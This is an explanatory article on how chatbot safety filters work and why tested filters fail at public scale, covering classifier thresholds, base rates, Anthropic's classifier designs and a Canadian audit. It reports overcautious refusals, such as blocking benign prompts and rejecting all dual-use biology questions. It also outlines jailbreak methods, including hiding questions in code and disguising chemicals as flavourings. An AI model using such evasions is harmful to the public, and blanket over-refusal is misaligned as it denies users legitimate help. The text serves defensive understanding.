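# Why chatbot safety filters that pass pre-release tests can fail in public use

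## What a safety wrapper is and how it can fail

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude combines a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from enormous amounts of it, with other software. The safety wrapper is the part of that software that limits what people can get from the model. It consists of hidden instructions, filters that screen messages and replies, rules that send certain conversations to a different model, and monitoring of accounts. Companies test the wrapper before release, sometimes at great length, but a wrapper that does well in those tests can still fail once the public starts using it.

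### One message from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaning products should not be stored together. Before the model receives the question, the app adds a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that the company wrote and the user never sees. Some products also consider who seems to be asking. According to *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a Canadian study of four consumer chatbots, OpenAI has been rolling out a model since January 2026 that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as time of day and usage patterns. If the estimate is unclear, the app applies its restricted teen settings.

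The question then reaches an input classifier, an automated system that scores text for likely harm. The company chooses a threshold, the score above which the wrapper acts. A question about cupboards should score low and pass through. The response to a high score varies by product. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes two usual outcomes, warning the user and blocking the reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a less visible option. If a user seems to be trying to produce spam, for example, the software can steer the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt. The wrapper can also send the message to another model, as Anthropic does when it routes flagged requests for its Claude Fable 5 model to a safer one.

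If the message gets through, the model writes its reply one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and an output classifier checks the reply as it is written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the classifier estimates at each token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold. Chatbots display text while they are still producing it, so a filter that waited for the complete reply would either delay every answer or flag harmful text after the user had read it. Other output controls add material, such as a crisis line number when the conversation turns to self-harm.

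The last stage comes later and concerns the account more than the message. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model, lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside the live classifiers. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may then act against an account. OpenAI says it rarely bans accounts, and its *Transparency and content moderation* says OpenAI will reverse an enforcement action if the user's appeal succeeds.

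People make some of these later decisions, and they also use thresholds. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier, according to Steel and colleagues. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some of them urged the company to tell the police. Its leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat and did not report it. OpenAI later lowered that threshold.

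All of these controls are optional, and the same model can reach the public through several products with different controls switched on. Steel and colleagues distinguish the consumer system (the app or website) from the developer system (the interface, or API, that other companies use to build the model into their own products). The developer system usually has fewer controls, so a person using a third-party companion app may be talking to a familiar model with far fewer safeguards.

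### Refusals that come from training

Besides adding a wrapper, developers train the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), for example, describes training ChatGPT to distinguish fictional, historical or political talk about violence from talk that is moving towards a threat. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces, so the resulting refusals carry over to every product that uses the model, while the wrapper remains with the company that runs it.

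The main reason for having a wrapper is that trained refusals leave gaps. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of disguised cyberattack requests, up from 59% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for something else to catch. There is also a theoretical reason to expect gaps. Steel and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and others (2024) that, even after alignment training, a long enough adversarial prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of.

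Users may find it hard to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from the safety wrapper around it. A hard block may show an error message or close the conversation. But a polite "I can't help with that" could result from the model's weights, the standing system prompt, or an instruction that a classifier had just added, and the model writes the sentence in all three cases. Users may also not know which model wrote it. When Steel and colleagues used a free ChatGPT account, the app mostly served them a small model, GPT-5.3-mini, and occasionally started a conversation on the flagship GPT-5.5 before switching to the smaller one partway through.

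Trained auditors do little better than users here. Steel and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack against ChatGPT through the API and through the app. The attacks succeeded in 62% of runs through the API and 38% through the app. They note that this gap doesn't measure what the app's wrapper adds, because the app was serving different models from the one they had tested through the API, and they saw no visible block in any run. The gap might come from silent filters, the change of model, or both. Against Claude's small Haiku model, attacks succeeded in only 2% of runs through the API, so the model's training seems to have stopped nearly all of those attacks, leaving little for the app's wrapper to block.

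In newer systems, the wrapper and the model's training also affect each other. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The flag comes from monitoring, which is part of the wrapper, while the refusal comes from training. A flagged user sees the model become more cautious but has no way of finding out why.

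The distinction matters most when something goes wrong, because the repairs differ. A company can change a filter's threshold or the system prompt without changing the model. If the model's trained refusals have a gap, the company may need to train it further, or use a filter to cover the gap in the meantime.

### Four kinds of failure

The ways a wrapper can fail are easier to see in a harmless example. Suppose a public library has a chatbot that recommends novels, and a wrapper whose only job is to stop the chatbot from giving away endings.

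A miss, or false negative, is an exchange that the wrapper should have stopped but did not. For example, a reader halfway through a book asks in plain words who committed the murder, without trying to get around the wrapper. The classifier gives the question a low score, and the chatbot names the murderer.

Another reader knows about the rule and wants to beat it. He disguises his request until the filter no longer detects it, and he gets his ending. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that produces a response the safeguards were meant to stop. The outcome is the same as in the first case, but this reader worked for it and may be able to repeat it. Most published figures concern this kind of failure. Steel and colleagues had an attacking model press each chatbot for up to 20 turns, and 145 of their 420 attacks, or 35%, ended in full compliance. They note that the test simulates a determined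 user, not one who asks naively, so the 35% doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong.

A wrapper can also fail by blocking a harmless request, which is called a false alarm or false positive. For example, a classifier might react to the word "end" and block a question about how to end a loan early. A false positive doesn't do the kind of harm a miss can, but it can make a wrapper look better than it is. Meta AI had one of the lowest attack success rates in the Canadian study, 5%, and its classifier blocked 87% of runs. It blocked them at the benign opening prompts, before the attack had escalated. Those prompts were about subjects such as nutrition and body image, or coping with school pressure, and a person with an innocent interest in them might well have been blocked too. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the new checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including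 work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Finally, the library might launch a phone app without connecting the filter to it, or connect the filter but set its threshold too high for any score to reach. Either way, even an excellent classifier blocks nothing. People can easily mistake a missing or misconfigured filter for one that an attacker has defeated. When Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their system, one participant's report at first looked like a sweeping success. In fact, an error in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier flagged the reply.

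### Failure against which aim?

Whether a leak counts as a failure depends on what the wrapper was meant to do. If it was meant to stop every harmful exchange of a certain kind, a single miss is a failure. Few developers of safeguards claim that much. In a report on its ASL-3 protections, the tier it introduced for models that might help people build chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says its live defences "substantially increase the time and skill required" to extract dangerous information. Defences that do this are useful even if some attackers eventually succeed.

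Sharma and colleagues similarly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours, so an amateur could rely on it at every step of a long and difficult project. The researchers recruited outsiders for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make safeguards fail. The outsiders extracted some harmful information, but none found a method that got answers to most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This result met the stated aim but would not meet a stricter aim of blocking all harmful information.

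Both aims are reasonable, but for different harms. Making an attack take more effort suits dangers that require a long series of correct answers, such as producing a weapon. It suits self-harm much less well, because a single reply may do the damage and a teenager may get that reply without any effort. The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't fit neatly under either aim. Monitoring succeeded in noticing a dangerous user but failed to get a warning to somebody who could act on it, and the fault lay in a human decision that no test of the classifier would have examined.

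What testers count as a successful attack depends on their aims, so a figure for "attacks stopped" means little without that definition. Steel and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply scored at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how convincing and how specific it is. A vague but unpleasant answer therefore counted as a failed attack.

### The size of the public, and an argument

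ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026 by OpenAI's own count, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). OpenAI had reported 900 million in February. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that this is a count of people. The number of messages must be larger, since many users send more than one a week.

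A typical safety test set contains hundreds or thousands of prompts. The Canadian study, which covered four products in two languages, used 420 valid conversations built around ten harmful objectives. ChatGPT alone has nearly three million weekly users for each of those conversations. Some tests are much bigger. OpenAI compared Astra's conduct with its predecessor's in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, though it was testing for the model's own misbehaviour, not the filters around it. Even in that test, there was only one task for about every 22,000 weekly ChatGPT users.

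The difference in numbers is one part of a more general argument about what a good test result is worth. It has four premises:

1. Public use is far larger than any test.
2. Opponents adapt: people who want to get past a wrapper can see what it blocks and try something else.
3. Users differ from testers, in who they are and in what they bring to the conversation.
4. The service that runs for the public differs from the one that the testers examined.

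The conclusion is that passing tests is weak evidence that the wrapper will hold.

A modest test is still useful, because a wrapper that fails it will almost certainly fail in public. Passing it is less informative. Steel and colleagues also conclude that a single pass is "weak evidence of safety". They repeated each attack up to three times, and in 27% of cases the product gave way on some attempts but not others. Some of that variation came from their attacking model, which wrote new prompts on each attempt, so not all of it can be attributed to the chatbots.

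How much each premise matters also depends on the aim. If the aim is to block every harmful exchange, the first premise may be enough by itself, because even one miss among a billion users is a failure. If the aim is to make causing harm difficult, one miss matters little, and the second premise is more important. It concerns whether a method that took one person weeks to find stays difficult for the next person.

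## How filters decide, and what each setting costs

Lowering a classifier's threshold stops more harmful exchanges but also more harmless ones, while raising it lets more of both through. The size of each drawback depends heavily on how rare harmful exchanges are among everything people type.

### From text to a score

Many safety classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the model they guard. In Anthropic's 2025 system, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, the input classifier receives the user's whole prompt inside a template that explains the task. It then predicts the next token, which is a verdict, so the probability of a "harmful" verdict can serve as the score.

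The output classifier must produce a new estimate at every token of the reply, so the researchers attached a small component to a language model. The component turns the model's internal state into a single number, the logit *z*, which can be positive or negative. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95. A score of 0.8 doesn't guarantee that four in five messages with that score are harmful, even though it looks like a probability, because real messages come in a different mix from the examples the classifier learned from.

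Suppose the classifier for the library chatbot, which must not give away endings, scores "Who wrote this?" at 0.05 and "Who is the murderer?" at 0.95. Any sensible threshold allows the first question and blocks the second. But suppose it also scores "Does this book have a dog in it?", which is harmless, at 0.65, and "My sister won't tell me who did it, will you?", which isn't, at 0.6. Any threshold low enough to block the question about the sister also blocks the one about the dog. Moving the threshold only changes which mistake the library makes, and the library would need a better classifier to avoid both.

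Overlaps like this are common because harmful and harmless requests use the same words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the start-up Astroware AI on its open input classifier, notes that words about weapons or malware also appear in journalism and defensive security. The developers therefore trained the classifier on matched pairs, generating for each harmful subcategory a harmless twin with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller of their two models still flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The developers attribute most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks, though they are judging their own product. A false-alarm rate of 4.3% would make a consumer chatbot very annoying to use, but the rate should be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains far fewer borderline prompts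 than benchmarks do.

A developer can start by choosing what rate of false alarms to tolerate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as lead authors, Sharma and colleagues describe the successor to the 2025 system. They ran classifiers over WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and set the thresholds so that each system refused 0.1% of them. Once the threshold is fixed this way, the miss rate depends on the classifier's quality. On live Claude traffic, two systems with this setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of requests, so even the false-alarm rate differed in use, in this case for the better.

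### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, which makes 1,000 harmful conversations a day. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of those and flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. These numbers are illustrative, though 0.05% is close to the rate Anthropic reports for its newest system.

The classifier catches 990 harmful conversations and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 0.05% of the 99,999,000 harmless conversations, or about 50,000. That makes nearly 51,000 flags a day, of which only about 2% are correct.

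If *h* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

The quantity *h* is the base rate, and it strongly affects what share of flags are correct. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, two in three of the same classifier's flags would be correct at the same threshold. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 99.95% would be correct. A company that looked only at the test-set figure would greatly overestimate how many flags would be correct on its own traffic. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, getting even half of the flags right requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, which is one-fiftieth of the rate in the example.

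Now suppose the company lowers the threshold to halve the 10 daily misses, and the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, to 0.5% (again an invented figure). The wrapper now stops 5 more harmful conversations a day and about 450,000 more harmless ones, or 90,000 for each extra catch. A company could reasonably accept that ratio for requests that might help someone build a weapon, but it would be absurd for mild rudeness. This is one reason to have separate classifiers and thresholds for different kinds of harm.

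The consequences of a false alarm also depend on what happens after the flag. If a flag ends the conversation, 50,000 people a day lose a legitimate answer. If it sends the conversation to an employee who needs two minutes to read it, the company needs more than 200 people reading for eight hours a day, and 98% of what they read will be harmless. The company can also send the flagged exchange to a second, more accurate classifier, as Anthropic now does.

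### From written rules to a working classifier

The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describe what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The allowed categories are meant to limit false alarms, since without them a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemistry as suspicious.

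The researchers then wrote the training examples with a "helpful-only" language model, one trained to be useful but not trained to refuse requests. They chose it because an ordinary chatbot would refuse to write half of the material. The model generated questions covering the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals.

Language models tend to write tidier text than attackers do, so the researchers translated and paraphrased the examples and wrapped some of them in known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and asked it to invent new attacks. Finally, they added a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors rather than real users.

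The researchers trained both the input and the output classifier on this material, and meant each to cover some of the other's weaknesses. For example, an attacker could ask for the reply in a private code that the output classifier would have trouble reading, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for people to collect and label real ones.

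Sharma and colleagues reported that, in automated tests on jailbreaks kept out of training, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic measured that rise on a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*, so it amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic describes the rise as not statistically significant, meaning chance could explain it, but a sample of that size can't rule out a larger increase either. At 100 million conversations a day, a rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 380,000 more refusals daily.

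These figures also describe a later version than the one outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking. The designers of that earlier prototype had put robustness first and accepted far more refusals. Anthropic's 2025 results therefore don't show that a single system can have both the prototype's resistance to human attackers and the 0.38% figure.

### The two-stage system of 2026

Further testing of the 2025 design exposed a weakness in having one classifier read only the prompt and another only the reply. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code, where the input classifier missed it, and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model call chemicals food flavourings, so that the reply looked like a recipe to the classifier that read only the reply.

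These disguises also make the model's answers worse. When Sharma and colleagues applied two of them to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The researchers were worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the prompt that produced it. It was harder to get around but cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To reduce the cost, they added a cheaper classifier that checks everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious. This first classifier can raise many false alarms because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. In the first version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

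In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe rather than a separate language model. As Claude produces each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a logit. Because Claude has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

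A probe that reacted to every token would raise a false alarm whenever a single word scored high. The researchers therefore trained it on averages over 16 tokens, so only a run of high-scoring tokens raises the score much. A harmful reply may also begin harmlessly. If the training penalised the probe for giving such an opening a low score, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. The training formula therefore puts most of the weight on the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, and very little on openings that it scores as harmless.

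When the probe's score passes its threshold, the exchange goes to a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

Suppose the probe outputs a logit of 2, which on its own corresponds to a score of 0.88, and the stronger classifier outputs −3. The final logit is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a score of about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the user would get the reply despite the probe's high score.

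Anthropic tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%, or about 1 in 110 escalated exchanges. The table compares this system with the three that the researchers tested while developing it.

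| System | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost | Serious breaches found in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then stronger classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 |

The 3.5 in the cost column is a percentage of the computation the older classifiers used, not of Claude's own. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the addition to Claude's computation at about 1%. The two figures roughly agree, since 3.5% of the 2025 overhead of 23.7% is a little under 1%.

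The refusal rate improved less than it first appears. The researchers compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it, and its clear improvement is that it needs less computation.

The last column counts attacks that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The researchers express this as a rate per thousand red-teaming queries, which is 0.00505 for the final system. Every query in the count came from somebody trying to get past the filters, so this isn't a miss rate for ordinary traffic. The rate also rests on a single successful attack. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four such attacks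 on average, but there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing one or none. This calculation treats the queries as independent, which they aren't, because attackers learn from their failures. The evidence favours the final system but doesn't settle whether it is better. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

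### Why layers help less than multiplication suggests

Sharma and colleagues compare their defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but an attack gets through only where the holes line up. Two layers that each miss 1% of harmful exchanges would together miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, if their misses were independent.

That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so an exchange that gets past the first is no harder for the second to catch than any other. In practice, it's likely to be harder. It may be in a language that both layers handle badly, or use a disguise that was absent from both layers' training data. Suppose the second layer still misses only 1% of harmful exchanges overall, but misses 30% of those that got past the first. Together the layers then miss 0.3% of harmful exchanges, 30 times as many as if they failed independently.

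Of the 1,000 harmful conversations a day in the earlier example, the first layer lets 10 through. If the two layers fail independently, the second reduces that to one every ten days. At the 30% miss rate, three get through every day. The second layer is still worth having, but a company that multiplied the two layers' miss rates from testing would underestimate its misses by a factor of 30.

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap among their own classifiers by ranking about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming by each classifier's score and comparing the rankings. The rankings from two external classifiers (separate language models that read the text) were more alike than those from a probe and an external classifier, even though all of them were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external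 classifiers. This suggests that a second layer is more useful if it works from different information, as the probe does by using activations instead of text. The researchers chose the best weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to measure it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

Anthropic's two-stage system also differs from the Swiss-cheese model, because the stronger classifier receives only the exchanges that the probe escalates and can't catch a harmful one that the probe misses. The misses therefore roughly add up. If each stage missed 1% independently, the pair would miss about 2%. False alarms shrink, because a harmless exchange usually has to look suspicious at both stages before the user loses a reply. This is why, in the version with two exchange classifiers, the researchers set the first threshold low enough to flag the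 vast majority of attacks in their red-teaming data and left the second stage to clear the harmless exchanges. The model's own trained refusals and later monitoring of accounts can catch what such a system misses.

### What the wrapper adds in a real product

Outsiders can't test one layer of a commercial chatbot at a time. The nearest substitute is the Canadian audit, in which Steel and colleagues compared developer interfaces with consumer products. They did this for three of the four products they audited, with 60 valid runs for each combination.

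| Product | Attacks that succeeded, developer interface | Attacks that succeeded, consumer product | Same model in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | No |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Partly |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Yes, Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public interface | 5% | Unknown |

The success rate fell from the second column to the third only for ChatGPT, which suggests that the consumer product's extra controls do not always add protection. The cause of ChatGPT's drop is uncertain because the model also changed. The drop was also uneven. Attackers who wanted help making fake intimate images of a real person succeeded in all six runs through the developer interface and all six through the app.

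Google's app used the same Gemini model as the developer interface for 60% of the test account's traffic and a lighter model for the rest. The auditors never saw the app block a conversation. Attacks succeeded slightly more often in the app than through the developer interface. That difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the app's wrapper was stopping these attacks.

Claude offers the cleanest comparison because the developer interface and the app used the same model. One attack in 60 succeeded through the developer interface and four in 60 through the app. All four successful app attacks asked for help with fake intimate images, whereas Constitutional Classifiers target weapons. However, the auditors reached the developer interfaces through a broker, OpenRouter, which may not have served the models exactly as the companies do.

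The audit also tested a gentler control, showing a crisis line number. A number or similar resource appeared in 49 of 84 self-harm runs, but in three of those 49 the chatbot then still produced the harmful content. A wrapper can therefore add the number as designed and still fail to protect the reader.

The audit doesn't measure the downside of strict filters, since the auditors didn't score wrongly blocked requests. Meta AI's classifier often reacted to harmless opening messages, and users could lose access to their accounts for 24 hours as a result.

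### Who pays for a strict setting

False alarms fall mostly on particular people, which an average rate doesn't show. Suppose that 1 million of the 100 million daily conversations are about biology, and that 40,000 of the 50,000 false alarms occur in them. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but the rate for biology conversations is 4%. A researcher who starts 25 of them a day would have about one blocked. Sharma and colleagues found a tendency in this direction when they set the probe and the external classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, though they don't report by how much.

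The best-known case happened during an outbreak of hantavirus, a virus that people usually catch from rodents. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, tried to use Claude to work with information about a pathogen. Digital Trends writes that Claude's restrictions "reportedly interfered" with the work, while The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* says they blocked the researchers. Both accounts rely on the same Wall Street Journal investigation, which CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) dates to 25 July. Neither account explains what the researchers asked, how long the problem lasted, or whether a classifier or the model's training was responsible. The case therefore can't show that a particular threshold was wrong,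 but it does show that a false alarm can disrupt urgent public health work.

*Same vaccine question, three AI models, different answers* is a scientist's essay about using AI for research on a Lassa fever vaccine. The scientist accepts the need for biological safeguards but worries that they burden some parts of the world more than others.

OpenAI, by contrast, reportedly leaned toward fewer refusals. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which also draws on the Journal's reporting, executives told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, because refusals would block health researchers. Meanwhile, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons or biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. A lenient threshold doesn't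 explain all of this, since OpenAI had also made the model more capable. Still, the two companies had the kinds of problems you would expect from opposite settings.

Steel and colleagues argue that the market pushes companies towards leniency, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to rivals, while harming someone rarely loses the company a customer and often nobody else hears of it. Their argument probably applies better to everyday requests than to specialist ones. Virologists are a tiny share of any chatbot's users, so a company could block many of their questions with little effect on its business, but one answer that helped somebody make a weapon would do the company far more damage.

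Better classifiers would ease the trade-off, but some requests can't be sorted by their text alone. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Anthropic's classifiers flagged a request to draft a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Scientists developing vaccines often use the same methods as somebody trying to make a virus more dangerous, so two people with opposite aims could send much the same request. This one was more worrying because the person who sent it was affiliated with a military research institute and tried to get around the refusal by using VPNs to reach less restricted models.

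Anthropic banned some of the accounts in its report and restricted other suspicious ones to older, less capable models. This restriction is a middle option between answering and refusing, and it depends on who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic has also lowered its threshold for refusing, and its later Fable 5 model rejects all such dual-use biology questions, including those from people with good reasons to ask.

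## Why rare failures become likely at high volume

The first reason to doubt a good test result is that users send far more queries than testers do. Even if both groups send the same kinds of query, a company can run a large, honest test, see no failures, and then have several every day after release.

### The chance of at least one failure

Let *p* be the chance that one conversation goes wrong, so the chance that it goes well is 1 − *p*. If conversations are independent, the chance that two in a row go well is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

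1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a test of 1 million conversations, the formula gives a 9.5% chance of seeing it. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume in the earlier examples, the company should expect ten of these failures daily, and a day without any would come about once in 60 years. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same failure rate and test size as an example of what OpenAI's simulated releases are unlikely to catch.

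| Failure rate | Failures at 100 million conversations a day | Chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 | Chance of appearing in a test of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 a day | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 a day | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 a day | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 a day | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 every ten days | 0.001% | 0.1% |

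When a test is just large enough to produce one failure on average, the chance of seeing at least one is 63%, as the table shows. It is easy to mistake an average of one failure for a guarantee of one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes this mistake in a footnote about a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million failure rate. That model would average one failure a day, but some days would have two or three, and more than a third would have none.

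### What a clean test rules out

Testers usually face the reverse problem. They know that they ran *n* conversations and saw no failures, and they want to know how high the failure rate could still be. One approach is to look for the rate at which a clean result would be a surprise, say a 1-in-20 event:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* log(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At 100 million conversations a day, that limit corresponds to 30,000 failures a day.

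The 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. The 0.03% limit applies to all 100 million conversations if the 10,000 tests were a random sample of ordinary conversations, but only to harmful requests if the tests were all harmful requests. With 1,000 harmful requests a day, as in the earlier example, a miss rate of 0.03% would mean about one miss every three days. A clean result is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says which kind of test it ran.

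The rule of three also assumes that testers would recognise a failure from a single example. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real ChatGPT replies from GPT-5.4. They assumed that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They found none, which let them rule out any that occurred in more than 0.00286% of replies. The rule of three would have given a limit less than a sixth as high. A new kind of misbehaviour could therefore still occur up to 2,860 times in every 100 million replies.

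Measuring a failure rate takes much more data than showing that it falls below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that a tester would need about 10 million queries to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate. A sample of that size contains about 100 failures, and chance typically moves that count up or down by about 10. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the same precision would take a billion queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At 100 million conversations a day, failures in that range would occur between 1,000 times a day and once every ten days.

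### Some queries are much riskier than others

So far *p* has been an average over all conversations. Individual queries differ enormously, and testers can learn something from the differences.

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single reply to it shows a given behaviour. A tester who takes one reply learns only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but with 1,000 replies the tester can distinguish a query that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time from one that almost never does.

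Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, in plain wording and without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable reply to each question, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful answer. When the researchers took 10,000 random replies to each question, 74% got at least one. The figure rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The models' safety ranking could also change with the number of replies. Llama looked safer than Qwen until that number reached about 1,000 per question.

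The automated judge may have wrongly scored some of those replies as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then by the formula above it would flag at least one reply for 63% of questions whose replies were all harmless. The same judge scored Olmo's replies, and Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, but its accuracy could differ between models.

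A query's elicitation probability also depends heavily on its wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rephrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to more than 1 in 4. Such a large increase isn't typical, but a large public will ask the same question in far more than 25 ways, and some people will use the worst wording by accident.

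Failures can therefore be concentrated in a small number of queries. Kim and colleagues found this in school mathematics, where they could check nearly every version of a problem. They generated about 100,000 versions of each problem template by changing the names and numbers. In one template about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors came from versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Two other models had similar weak spots, which accounted for 81% and 86% of their errors on particular templates. The results show how a model with an excellent average can fail reliably on one narrow kind of input, although they concern arithmetic rather than safety, and a conversation has no short list of parts to vary.

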